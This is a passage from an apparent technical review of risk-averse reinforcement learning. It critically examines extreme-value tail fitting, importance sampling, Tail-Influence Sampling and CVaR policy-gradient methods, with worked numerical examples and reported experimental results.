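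| Task | Failures, EVAC (%) | Failures, best other (%) | Reward, EVAC | Reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9 | 16.6 | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7 | 11.1 | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0 | 14.8 | 173 | 588 |
| One large hazard | 0.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Several small hazards | 2.6 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

EVAC's agents were clearly more cautious, but they earned considerably less reward on Hopper and Walker2d. Whether EVAC's tail estimates were more accurate is less clear. Somavaji NS and colleagues compared each critic's distribution with the returns its agent actually received, and EVAC had by far the smallest 1-Wasserstein distance. On Hopper, for example, it was 0.64, against 28 or more for the others. But each critic predicted the returns of a different policy. An agent that avoids the penalties has steadier returns, which are easier to predict, and on Hopper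 EVAC's returns were almost all around 129 or 130.

Moving the threshold to the 10% quantile raised the failure rate on HalfCheetah from 2.9% to 35%, yet the reported CVaR improved from 157 to 184. Its formula averages the critic's own quantiles, so the higher number may only mean a more optimistic critic.

The proof that a GPD reduces variance is also weaker than it looks. It compares two estimates of an extreme quantile, one from a sample of all returns and the other from an equally large sample of tail returns measured from a known threshold. With the threshold at 4%, the second estimate of the 0.5% quantile has 28 times less variance. But a sample of 10,000 returns includes only about 400 from that tail. If the second estimate uses only those 400, its variance is just 12% lower, and that reduction comes from treating the threshold as known. Any real gain must come from the GPD's smooth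 curve, which the proof does not use.

*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same construction, with the threshold at the 5% quantile. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated trading desk that receives about one client option order a day. Each day the agent decides how much of the portfolio's gamma to hedge. Gamma is the rate at which the portfolio's sensitivity to the stock price changes as that price moves. At a volatility of 50%, agents trained on the 1% quantile had a realised 1% quantile of −12.7, against −14.5 for the same critic without a GPD. For agents trained on CVaR at 1%, the realised 1% quantile was −13.0 with the GPD and −14.6 without it. At volatilities of 10% and 40%, EX-DRL did slightly worse, which Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute to using the same threshold level throughout.

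The weighting of the training loss may also explain some of the improvement. As printed, the loss averages the tail samples and the other samples separately and then adds the two averages, so the tail receives half of the total weight instead of 5%. Minimising this loss would place the nominal 5% quantile at the target's 0.5% quantile, which would make an agent more cautious even if the GPD added no information.

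A deeper problem is that EVAC and EX-DRL both fit the GPD to the critic's own quantiles. If the critic has missed a catastrophe, its low quantiles won't reflect it, and neither will the GPD. The critic trains on samples from that GPD, and each method then fits the next GPD to the critic's updated quantiles, without any new observations of the tail. EVAC's convergence proof doesn't cover this loop, because it treats the tail as the exact conditional distribution and omits the fitting step.

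The GPD can still smooth out some of the noise at the extreme end, because it ties the lowest quantiles to those just below the threshold, which are based on more observations. It would do this better if the fit gave less weight to the lowest quantiles, but neither method does this.

### Fitting the tail to sampled outcomes

Fitting the GPD to sampled returns avoids learning from the critic's errors. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks with a limit on cumulative cost. Its method, EVO, fits a GPD to costs above the mean, adds a GPD quantile to the expected cost, and requires the total to stay below the limit. In simulated navigation and robot control, EVO quickly brought average costs below the limit of 25 and kept them there. Its returns were comparable to those of a standard method that constrains only the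 expected cost.

These results show that the added safety margin works, but not that it measures the tail correctly. The mean is a low threshold for applying a theorem about extremes, and each fit in the experiments used only 20 samples. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the GPD may fit poorly when extreme costs barely differ from normal ones.

They also reuse costs from older policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail. With a ratio of 3, a cost of 10 enters the fit as 30, even if neither policy ever produced a cost that high. Importance sampling for a distribution would keep the cost at 10 and give it three times the weight.

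The peaks-over-threshold policy gradient (POTPG) of Davar and colleagues estimates the gradient without a critic. It simulates a batch of complete episodes, selects a threshold, fits the GPD and computes CVaR from the formula above. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates another batch with the same random numbers and threshold, and computes CVaR again. The difference between the two CVaR estimates, divided by the size of the change, estimates the gradient for that parameter.

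In a controlled test, losses followed an exact GPD whose scale depended on a single policy parameter. Each iteration used 2,000 losses to minimise the risk at the 0.2% level, so only four were in the tail. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best parameter faster than a method that averaged those four losses, and its advantage grew as ξ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. This is the most favourable setting for POTPG, because the tail has exactly the assumed shape at every threshold.

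The second test was more realistic: the agent hedged an option over 26 weeks and chose what share of its gamma to neutralise in order to improve CVaR at 0.1%. Brute-force simulation, with a million paths for each of several shares, gave a best share of about 0.60 and a CVaR of −40.4 at that share. POTPG came closer to both values than sample averaging did, especially with 1,000 paths per iteration, where the tail contains a single observation. Neither method converged to the best share, even with 10,000 paths, because both methods' estimates are biased in finite samples.

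### Neural policies

For each update, POTPG needs a separate batch for every policy parameter. A network with three inputs and four hidden layers of 56 units has almost 10,000 weights, so it would need almost 10,000 batches per update. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026) removes this obstacle for simulators through which derivatives can be computed.

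Their method estimates the GPD from the mean M and variance V of the excesses:

ξ = ½(1 − M²/V), σ = M(1 − ξ)

Each step from the policy's weights through the losses, excesses and GPD to CVaR is then an ordinary formula, so automatic differentiation can compute the whole gradient in one pass. The threshold stays fixed during this pass. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method uses the empirical CVaR. It also restricts ξ to between 0 and ½, which excludes tails as heavy as those with ξ = 0.6 and 0.8 in the 2024 test.

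They proved that this gives the exact gradient of the sample formula, as long as no loss lies exactly at the threshold, but they note that this does not make it a consistent estimate of the gradient of the true CVaR. The difference can be large, because the calculation also holds fixed which losses exceed the threshold. In the example with u = 10, σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2, suppose a change in the policy makes every loss larger by a small amount ε. The true CVaR falls by ε. With the set of excesses fixed, their mean rises by ε while their variance stays the same, so the formula for ξ gives a lighter tail. The computed CVaR therefore rises by about 0.9ε, and the gradient has the wrong sign. POTPG avoids this because it recounts the excesses after each change.

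The controlled test could not reveal such an error. It again used GPD losses, with ξ = 0.4 and a scale that depended on two policy parameters. Since the policy affected only the scale, any gradient with the right sign pointed towards the optimum at (2, −1). The GPD method started from (4, −3) and reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 iterations, using 2,000 losses in each. Training on the empirical CVaR followed a similar path.

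The main experiment tested deep hedging, in which a neural network decides how much stock to hold against an option. The agent had sold a call option with a strike price of 140 on a stock that started at 100, and could adjust its position on 63 trading days. Over the whole period, the stock had a roughly 2.5% chance of a jump, typically of about 50%. Two otherwise identical networks were trained to improve CVaR at 0.1%, one with the empirical estimate and one with the GPD.

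Over four training runs, the GPD method improved the validation CVaR faster during the first 15 epochs and varied less between runs. After about 20 epochs the two methods had similar CVaRs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of cases with the largest option payoffs. The table gives the results as returns.

| Test paths | Measure | Empirical CVaR | GPD |
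|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mean | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Ordinary | 5% quantile | −6.23 | −6.11 |
| Ordinary | Worst | −50.09 | −48.80 |
| Largest payoffs | Mean | −17.49 | −10.03 |
| Largest payoffs | 5% quantile | −49.22 | −35.46 |
| Largest payoffs | Worst | −114.27 | −84.36 |

The GPD policy did much better when the payoff was extreme. But CVaR averages a policy's own worst outcomes, which don't necessarily occur when the payoff is largest. If the two policies have similar CVaRs at 0.1%, as the validation results suggest, the GPD policy probably has some of its worst losses on paths with smaller payoffs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against inferring from the table that overall risk fell by the same amount.

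They repeated the comparison with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths. The GPD policy did better on the extreme paths at every size, but neither method improved steadily with more data. These samples have 50 to 400 observations in the 0.1% tail. If scarce tail data caused the difference, it should shrink as the sample grows, but they report no such trend. The two methods also follow different gradients, which could cause a lasting difference between the policies however well each method estimates the tail.

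### Catastrophes that do not fit the curve

Catastrophes can have different causes from ordinary bad outcomes, in which case we can infer little about them from the size of the ordinary bad outcomes. A stock that jumps is a mild example. If all the excesses are equal, as in the running example with a threshold between the two returns, V is zero and the formula for ξ cannot be used.

For a continuous example, suppose that 5% of returns are below −10. Of every 100 such returns, 98 have exponentially distributed excesses below −10 with a mean of 2, and the other two are catastrophes with a return of −100, so the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%. The table shows the results of applying the GPD formula to 2,000 episodes whose ordinary excesses have exactly their expected mean and variance.

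| Catastrophes in the sample | Estimated ξ | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −15.2 | −19.8 |
| Two | 0.45 | −22.7 | −54.5 |
| True value | – | −23.9 | −100 |

With two catastrophes in the sample, the GPD estimates CVaR at 1% nearly correctly but understates the severity of the 0.1% tail by about half. Averaging the two worst returns would give exactly −100. The GPD fits the catastrophes with a long, smooth tail that includes many returns between −20 and −90, where the real distribution has almost none. A threshold high enough to isolate the catastrophes would leave only two excesses to fit.

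A goodness-of-fit test may detect the problem, in which case POTPG and its neural extension fall back on the empirical CVaR. This safeguard is sensible, but passing the test is weak evidence of a good fit. Drees, de Haan and Li, in *Approximations to the Tail Empirical Distribution Function*, developed an Anderson–Darling type test whose null hypothesis is that the distribution satisfies the theorem's condition. Failing to reject it means only that the sample does not clearly contradict it. With 40 excesses, many different curves would pass. Pérez Mendoza and Godin make the same point about their threshold rule, and their consistency theorem assumes that the excesses follow a GPD exactly.

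In this example, 14% of samples of 2,000 episodes contain no catastrophe, and no test can help with those samples. The ordinary excesses then fit an exponential curve perfectly, and the estimated CVaR at 0.1% is −19.8. Using 100 excesses instead of two makes this estimate more precise but no closer to −100.

Even when outcomes vary continuously, the next extreme can be far outside the record. Smith and Weissman plot the hottest day of each year from 1984 to 2022 in Kelowna, British Columbia. On June 30, 2021, the temperature reached 44.6 °C, more than 5 °C above the maximum of any other year, so a curve fitted to the earlier maxima would have had no observation near that value. There is at least some reason to expect a smooth tail for temperature, but a robot's small stumbles carry no information about the height of a staircase it has never reached. The size of a fall down it has to come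 from a physical model or from tests on the stairs.

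## Can a fixed policy's tail be measured with fewer samples?

An evaluator with a simulator can measure a fixed policy's tail by generating more catastrophes rather than extrapolating to them. Importance sampling makes the rare event more frequent and weights the samples to correct for the change. Tail-Influence Sampling keeps the original probabilities and chooses which states and actions to simulate.

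### Making the catastrophe common

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 per episode, and the evaluator changes the simulator to raise it to 0.1. Each simulated catastrophe then gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The estimated probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes N, and it is correct on average because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Its variance is

(0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001²)/N = 0.000009/N,

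compared with 0.001 × 0.999/N = 0.000999/N for ordinary simulation, a 111-fold reduction. With 10,000 episodes, the standard deviation falls from 32% of the true probability to 3%, since the sample contains about 1,000 catastrophes instead of ten. Getting it down to 10% takes about 900 altered episodes or 100,000 ordinary ones.

The same weights work for CVaR. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, start from a formula based on the shortfall, which is the amount by which a return G is below a cutoff u, or zero if it is above. For returns, the formula is

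CVaR(α) = the maximum over u of [u − (mean shortfall below u)/α],

and the best u is the α-quantile. (This mean shortfall is not the "expected shortfall" of finance, which is CVaR itself.) In ordinary simulation most episodes have a shortfall of zero, and the number of samples needed grows like 1/α. Importance sampling multiplies each shortfall by its weight. If the catastrophe returns −100 and all other episodes return 10, the CVaR at 1% is −1. Its estimate from 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 3.5 with ordinary simulation and 0.33 with the altered simulator. Under certain assumptions about the tail, *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021) proves that a well-chosen change of distribution makes the required sample grow more slowly than any power of 1/α.

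In the first example, computing the weight of 0.01 requires the true probability, which is the quantity being estimated. The method is useful when the evaluator knows the probability of a trigger but not its consequences. Suppose a gust of wind has a probability of 0.001 and half of all gusts topple a robot. Raising the probability of a gust to 0.1 reduces the variance of the estimated probability of a fall by a factor of 105, and the evaluator only needs to know the true probability of a gust.

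*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents a learning algorithm based on this assumption. The algorithm is given the true probability of the rare event and can change it in the simulator, but it has no model of the rest of the dynamics and can't change them. It weights each temporal-difference target and moves the simulated probability towards the rare event's share of the state's value. In random processes with an event probability of 0.001, ordinary temporal-difference learning had larger errors even with 2,300 times as many transitions. In a simulated telecommunications network, the algorithm raised the failure rate of each link from once in four years to about once in 54 days. Both tests measured average returns, so they don't show how well the method estimates CVaR.

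### When the weights go wrong

An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so a change that seems reasonable for one step can be counterproductive over many. Suppose a gust has a probability of 0.00001 at each of 100 steps, and the evaluator raises it to 0.1. Nearly all real falls happen in episodes with exactly one gust, which make up 0.1% of real episodes. In the altered simulator, only 0.03% of episodes have exactly one gust, because the typical episode has ten. Raising the probability to 0.01 per step instead would put exactly one gust in 37% of episodes.

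Ideally, the simulator would weight each next state by its chance of leading to a catastrophe. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats that chance as a value function, which the evaluator can learn while adjusting the simulator. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes an adversary that earns high returns by causing the rare event. According to the paper, the variance is larger when the adversary's actions have less influence over what happens next.

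Choosing a good change of distribution requires some knowledge of how the rare outcome arises. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days, when the average is 18. Making every task four times as long on average worked badly, because one of the 10,000 simulated projects had 43% of the total weight and the effective sample size was only about five. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date in the original plan, reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

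Owen also shows an adaptive search that found only one of two equally likely danger regions and so underestimated the probability by about half. Such an estimate can look precise because the sample contains no sign of the other region. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) warns that a poor choice of sampling distribution can make the variance infinite.

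A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which some episodes come from the unaltered simulator. If these make up 10% of the sample and the evaluator computes weights relative to the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from altering the simulator badly, but a catastrophe that the altered simulator never produces would still rarely appear. If its probability is 0.001 in the unaltered simulator, it would appear about once in 10,000 episodes of the mixture.

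### Choosing where to sample

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach for simulators that can start from any chosen state and action. Each draw gives a reward and a next state. The evaluator uses many draws to estimate each state-action pair's transition law, the joint distribution of its reward and next state. It then combines these laws, working backwards from the last step, into a return distribution for the starting state and computes its CVaR. Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) is a rule for dividing a fixed number of draws among the pairs.

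The method begins by writing CVaR in terms of the mean shortfall below the quantile. In an example from the paper, returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88. The 10% quantile is 0.5, so only a return of 0 has a shortfall, and the mean shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. CVaR at 10% is therefore 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. If the estimated probability of a zero return were 0.05, the quantile would still be 0.5, but the CVaR would be 0.25. Small errors in the other two probabilities change the CVaR only if they change the probability of a zero return.

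The next step is to trace the shortfall back to individual state-action pairs. Suppose the policy chooses action A or action B with equal probability. A returns 0 with probability 8% and otherwise 1, while B returns 0.5 with probability 16% and otherwise 1, which gives the same overall distribution. A draw of 0 from A has a shortfall of 0.5. The policy chooses A half the time and the formula divides by α = 0.1, so the draw's effect on CVaR is −(0.5/0.1) × (0.5 − 0.04) = −2.3, where 0.04 is A's mean shortfall. A draw of 1 from A has an effect of +0.2. This effect is called the influence, and its standard deviation is 0.68 for A and zero for B, because B never returns less than the cutoff.

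In longer episodes the cutoff changes with each reward: after a reward R, the rest of the episode must return at least q − R to avoid a shortfall. One pass computes the mean shortfall for each combination of state, number of remaining steps and cutoff. A second pass computes how strongly each of these mean shortfalls affects the one at the start. If the policy can use a pair at several steps, TIS adds up a draw's effects at all of those steps before measuring the spread of the totals.

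If a pair with influence spread σ gets n draws, it contributes about σ²/n to the variance of the CVaR estimate. The total variance is smallest when n is proportional to σ, which is called Neyman allocation. With spreads of 3 and 1 and 400 draws, an equal split gives a variance of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05, while a split of 300 to 100 gives 0.04. In the example with A and B, Neyman allocation gives nearly all draws to A. Allocating by visits would give A half, and the best allocation for estimating the mean return would give it about 60%.

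The spreads depend on the unknown transition laws, so TIS first takes a pilot sample with the same number of draws from every pair. It uses this sample to fit a provisional model and estimate the spreads. It then divides a small share of the remaining draws equally among the pairs and allocates the rest in proportion to the estimated spreads. The final estimate uses only the new draws, but the pilot draws still count towards the budget.

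### Results on small simulated tasks

In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction or to either side, with equal probability. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The test used 20-step episodes and 149 state-action pairs, with an average budget of 400 draws per pair. The inventory task has eight stages with seasonal demand and occasional disruptions that destroy stock, with a budget of 1,200 draws for each combination of stage and state. The table gives mean squared errors for CVaR at 10%, multiplied by 1,000. All methods had the same number of simulated transitions.

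| Allocation | CliffWalking | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 217 | 0.176 |
| Complete episodes | 7.95 | 0.391 |
| By estimated visits | 3.19 | 0.161 |
| By influence on the mean | 2.31 | 0.152 |
| TIS | 1.88 | 0.116 |

On CliffWalking, TIS reduced the error by 76% compared with complete episodes, 41% compared with allocation by visits and 18% compared with allocation by influence on the mean. In the original reward units, the true CVaR is −813, or about eight falls. The typical error in those units was 4.3 for TIS and 8.9 for complete episodes.

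Much of the advantage over complete episodes comes from reusing estimates rather than from tail influence. Allocation by visits samples roughly the same places as complete episodes do, yet it had 60% less error because, like a bootstrapped critic, it reuses the estimate for a pair wherever the policy uses that pair. Complete episodes also use transitions inefficiently in the inventory task, where 49,200 transitions yield only 6,150 returns, of which 615 are in the worst 10%.

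Bourigault and colleagues repeated the inventory test with 18 combinations of disruption probability, disruption size and policy. TIS had a clearly smaller error than both complete episodes and allocation by visits in all 18 combinations, and it clearly beat allocation by influence on the mean in 17. However, the base disruption probabilities were 1% to 12% per stage and the tail level was 10%, far from the 0.25% level of a typical critic's lowest quantile.

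### When the pilot misses the danger

TIS can do worse than an equal split. In one test, a policy chose equally often among ten actions whose rewards had the same mean and variance. When only one action could produce a shortfall, TIS had 16% of the equal split's error with 400 draws per action. When all ten had the same influence, so that an equal split was best, TIS had 4.3 times the equal split's error. In that case, each action had a 1% chance of a zero reward, which a pilot of 101 draws missed 36% of the time, so TIS treated equally important actions very differently.

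If the pilot misses a rare outcome, the most dangerous pair can get too few draws. With the CliffWalking settings, the pilot takes 41 draws from each pair. A pair whose 41 draws all have the same effect on CVaR gets only about 25 of the later draws, compared with an average of 359. A catastrophic outcome with a probability of 1% would then be absent from both of that pair's samples, and so from the estimate, about half the time. If the whole budget were split equally, it would be absent less than 2% of the time.

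Anchored TIS reduces this danger by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on estimated visits. Its variance is at most about twice that of the better of the two allocations. Averaging protects dangerous pairs that the policy visits often, but both allocations may give few draws to those it rarely reaches. When the pilot was reliable, Anchored TIS had 16% more error than plain TIS on CliffWalking and 18% more on the inventory task.

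The anchor mattered most in tests with language models. In one workflow, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its answer five times. For two of the six models, plain TIS had 1.4 and 1.8 times the error of an equal split. Across all six, anchored TIS had 6% to 9% of the equal split's error, but complete runs did nearly as well, at 6% to 13%. In a second workflow, models reviewed answers to financial questions. Anchored TIS did better than complete runs for Phi-4-mini at the larger budgets but worse for Qwen3-4B, which made errors so rarely that few appeared in the pilot.

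Bourigault and colleagues proved that as the budget grows, TIS becomes as accurate as an allocation based on the true influences, even when the pilot's samples count toward the budget. The guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds for each fixed process but not at the same rate for all processes. For any budget, a catastrophe can be so rare that the pilot will probably miss it. The theorem also requires the tail level to lie strictly inside a jump of the distribution function, so it covers the running example at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

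The method also requires a simulator that can restart from each state separately. That is easy in a grid world, and in a language-model workflow if the prompt contains the whole state, but a physical robot can't be placed in the middle of a fall at will.

In one regime of rare failures, influence on the tail gives no advantage over influence on the mean. Suppose the chance of getting less than the maximum possible return x* is smaller than α. The worst fraction α of episodes then includes every failure, and the rest of it consists of episodes that return x*, so

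CVaR(α) = [mean − (1 − α)x*]/α.

In the running example at α = 5%, this gives a CVaR of (8.9 − 0.95 × 10)/0.05 = −12. Changes in CVaR are proportional to changes in the mean, and the best allocation is the same for both. The evaluator still needs to observe the failures, and any error in the mean is multiplied by 1/α in the CVaR.

This regime explains some of the results for the financial questions, where the two allocations were often identical. A mixture of visits and influence on the mean had a clearly smaller error than anchored TIS in 15 of 16 comparisons. Bourigault and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the difference between the tail-based and mean-based shares in the pilot, and using anchored TIS only if it is large. This rule chose the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 cases. In four of the seven errors, failures were so rare that the pilot greatly overestimated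 the difference.

### From a categorical estimator to quantiles

TIS uses a categorical estimator with a fixed grid of returns like C51's. When a return falls between two grid points, the estimator splits its probability between them to preserve the mean shortfall below every grid point. This makes it possible to trace the shortfall exactly from state to state.

However, the grid must be fine enough. For example, two certain rewards of 0.5 always add up to 1. But on a grid of 0, 1 and 2, the estimator gives a return of 0 a probability of 25%, so the estimated CVaR at 10% is 0 instead of 1. In the experiments, the grid included every possible partial return, which avoided this error.

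The allocation rule should carry over to a quantile critic, since it only needs the spread of each draw's effect on the final estimate. The formula for that effect would have to change, because a quantile critic doesn't preserve shortfalls when it reduces a distribution to m values, and because a draw's effect on a quantile depends on the density of returns at that quantile. Importance sampling doesn't remove this dependence. In the variance formulas in *The Dynamic Splitting Method with an application to portfolio credit risk* (2015), the variance of an importance-sampled quantile still has the squared density in its denominator, while that of CVaR does not. A pilot for a quantile critic would therefore have to estimate densities in the tail, where it has the fewest observations. The July theorems of Cheng, Peng and Zhang on the sampling error of quantile critics are a possible starting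 point, but TIS has not been tested with such a critic.

Importance weights are easier to add, by multiplying each QTD step by the weight of its transition. In the running example at the 0.5% level, raising the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 10% gives catastrophes a weight of 0.1 and ordinary episodes a weight of 1.1. With a step size of 1, the estimate still falls by only 0.005 per update on average, because the weights offset the extra catastrophes. But the variance of each update is about ten times smaller, so the step size can be ten times as large with the same total noise. The estimate then reaches −100 in about 2,000 updates instead of 20,000, though this still takes about 200 simulated catastrophes.

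## Why do CVaR policy gradients discard most episodes, and what recovers them?

A fixed policy has one return distribution, but an agent's return distribution changes each time it updates its policy to improve CVaR. The tail it should sample therefore depends on a policy it has not yet found. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes this difficulty for CVaR optimisation in general.

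Taking the action with the highest CVaR in each state, as estimated by a quantile critic, can fail to maximise the CVaR of the whole return. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem by adjusting the policy's parameters directly, using the returns of complete episodes. In the standard version, only the worst fraction α of episodes affects the adjustment.

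### The gradient and its estimator

Let θ be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. The environment's part does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the derivative of the logarithm, which leaves

g = sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state).

Moving θ slightly along g makes that episode's actions more likely. The ordinary policy gradient, which improves the mean return, is the average of g × R over all episodes, where R is an episode's return.

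The CVaR version follows from the formula used for importance sampling, in which CVaR is the maximum over u of u − (mean shortfall below u)/α. The best u is the α-quantile q. Because the expression is at its maximum there, a small shift in q has no first-order effect, and only the mean shortfall needs differentiating:

gradient of CVaR(α) = (1/α) × average of g × min(R − q, 0).

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this gradient by differentiating the tail integral, and they turned it into an estimator. The agent runs N episodes, sorts the returns and takes the one in position αN, rounded up, as the cutoff q̂. The estimate is

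(1/(αN)) × sum of gᵢ × (Rᵢ − q̂) over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂.

With N = 400 and α = 5%, 20 episodes are at or below the cutoff. The return of the twentieth sets the cutoff, so its weight is zero, and the other 19 determine the update. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.001 per episode is absent from 67% of such batches (0.999⁴⁰⁰).

Every weight in the sum is zero or negative, so the update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely but never directly makes a good episode's actions more likely.

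Weighting the worst episodes by their plain returns, without subtracting the cutoff, would give the wrong gradient. In the ordinary policy gradient, adding a constant to every return changes nothing on average because g averages to zero over all episodes. But g generally doesn't average to zero over the worst 5%, so a constant does change the result there. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from omitting the cutoff can be arbitrarily large.

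Their test, now mainly of historical interest, used Tetris, with α = 5% and 1,000 episodes per update. The policy trained for CVaR had a lower average score than the ordinary one but did better in its worst games, partly by avoiding deep wells, which can earn many points when filled but raise the stack. They also tried α = 1% with 200 episodes. The cutoff is then the second-lowest return, so when the returns all differ, each update depends on a single episode. Importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence.

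### Three faults

The first problem with CVaR policy gradients is that they waste data. At α = 5%, the agent has to run 8,000 episodes to base an update on 400 tail episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) proves that drawing all N episodes directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, provided that the error in the cutoff is negligible. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) compares discarding examples outside the tail in supervised learning to rejection sampling, which draws from the whole distribution and discards samples outside the target region.

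Greenberg and colleagues call the second fault blindness to success. In their Guarded Maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a zone where a guard demands a payment 20% of the time. The payment is exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points. Averaged over all episodes on the short path, the payment is 6.4 points, so this path has the best mean return. But in the worst 5% of those episodes, the payment averages about 76 points, so a longer path around the guard has the best CVaR.

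At times during training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long path in as many as half of its episodes. These episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the updates never used them. The agent learned only to avoid actions that had turned out badly, and making one bad action less likely doesn't identify the best alternative.

The third fault appears when the worst returns are all equal. Every return in the tail then equals the cutoff, so every weight is zero and the gradient vanishes. This usually happened in the maze, where the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and all returned −32.

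Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent rarely escapes by chance. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return and β exceeds α, the probability of a non-zero gradient at any of the next n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

For N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates. For β = 10%, it exceeds 1 after eight updates, so it guarantees nothing.

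A gradient can vanish because the objective itself is flat, rather than because of estimation error. In the running example at α = 0.5%, CVaR stays at −100 if the probability of a catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.9%.

Tamar and colleagues assumed continuous returns and suggested adding a little random noise to discrete ones, a detail they considered unimportant in practice. But noise that doesn't depend on the agent's actions gives no information about which actions are better. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extends the gradient formula to discrete returns, but this does not remove the plateau either.

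### What an error in the cutoff does

Suppose the cutoff in use is really the quantile at level a instead of α. Differentiating the gradient formula with respect to the cutoff shows that the expected gradient changes by about

((a − α)/α) × gradient of the quantile.

With 400 episodes and α = 5%, the standard deviation of a is about 1.1 percentage points, so the typical error is 22% of the quantile's gradient. In general, this relative error is about 1/√(Nα), where Nα is the expected number of episodes in the tail. The density of returns cancels out because, where returns are sparse, the cutoff is less certain but a given error in it puts fewer episodes on the wrong side.

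Tamar and colleagues proved that the resulting bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their convergence theorem therefore assumes that batches keep growing. One permitted schedule uses (log i)⁴ episodes at update i, or about 2,300 at the thousandth.

If the quantile function jumps near α, the estimator can produce a zero gradient from the batches with the most catastrophes. In the running example with α = 1% and N = 400, the cutoff is the fourth-lowest return. In the 57% of batches with four or more catastrophes, the cutoff is −100, so all weights are zero and the agent learns nothing. In a batch with three, the cutoff is 10 and each catastrophe gets a weight of −110.

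### Oversampling dangerous conditions

Greenberg and colleagues proposed CeSoR, a method with two parts. The first is a sampler that changes the conditions of the training episodes, such as the guard's probability and average payment. After each batch, it uses the cross-entropy method to refit the distribution of conditions to those that led to the worst returns. It starts with roughly the worst 20% of episodes and moves towards the worst α. Importance weights correct for this change in distribution.

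The second part is a soft risk level. Training starts at α = 100%, where CVaR equals the mean return, and steadily lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. The early updates therefore include successful episodes, and a flat tail can't make the gradient vanish.

In the maze experiment, the agent learned the long path only when trained with both the sampler and the soft risk level. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked the long path, and with the soft risk level alone, it learned the short one.

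The soft risk level fails on its own because the agent can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that always returns 5 and a risky option with the returns of the running example. The agent learns to take the risky option first because its mean is higher, at 8.9. At α = 5%, the safe option has a CVaR of 5 and the risky one a CVaR of −12, but an agent that always takes the risky option can't reach the safe one by small improvements. If it chooses the safe option in 3% of episodes, CVaR falls to −14.3, because returns of 5 replace returns of 10 in the worst 5%.

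In a driving game, an agent trained with CeSoR had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 1%, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR than a policy trained for the mean. These 2022 results compare CeSoR mainly with the standard CVaR gradient, which is a weak baseline.

CeSoR creates tail information by producing dangerous episodes that the agent would otherwise seldom meet, but it requires control over the training conditions. It also needs an estimate of the cutoff, which it takes from the 20% of each batch drawn under the original conditions. In a batch of 400, that is 80 episodes, so at α = 1% the cutoff is the lowest of 80 returns.

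Greenberg and colleagues also clip the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler raised the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 50%, the correct weight would be 0.02, but clipping would raise it to 0.2, giving each catastrophe ten times its correct weight. With exact weights, oversampling would leave the expected gradient unchanged, so clipping may explain some of the caution CeSoR keeps while the risk level is still high.

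### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

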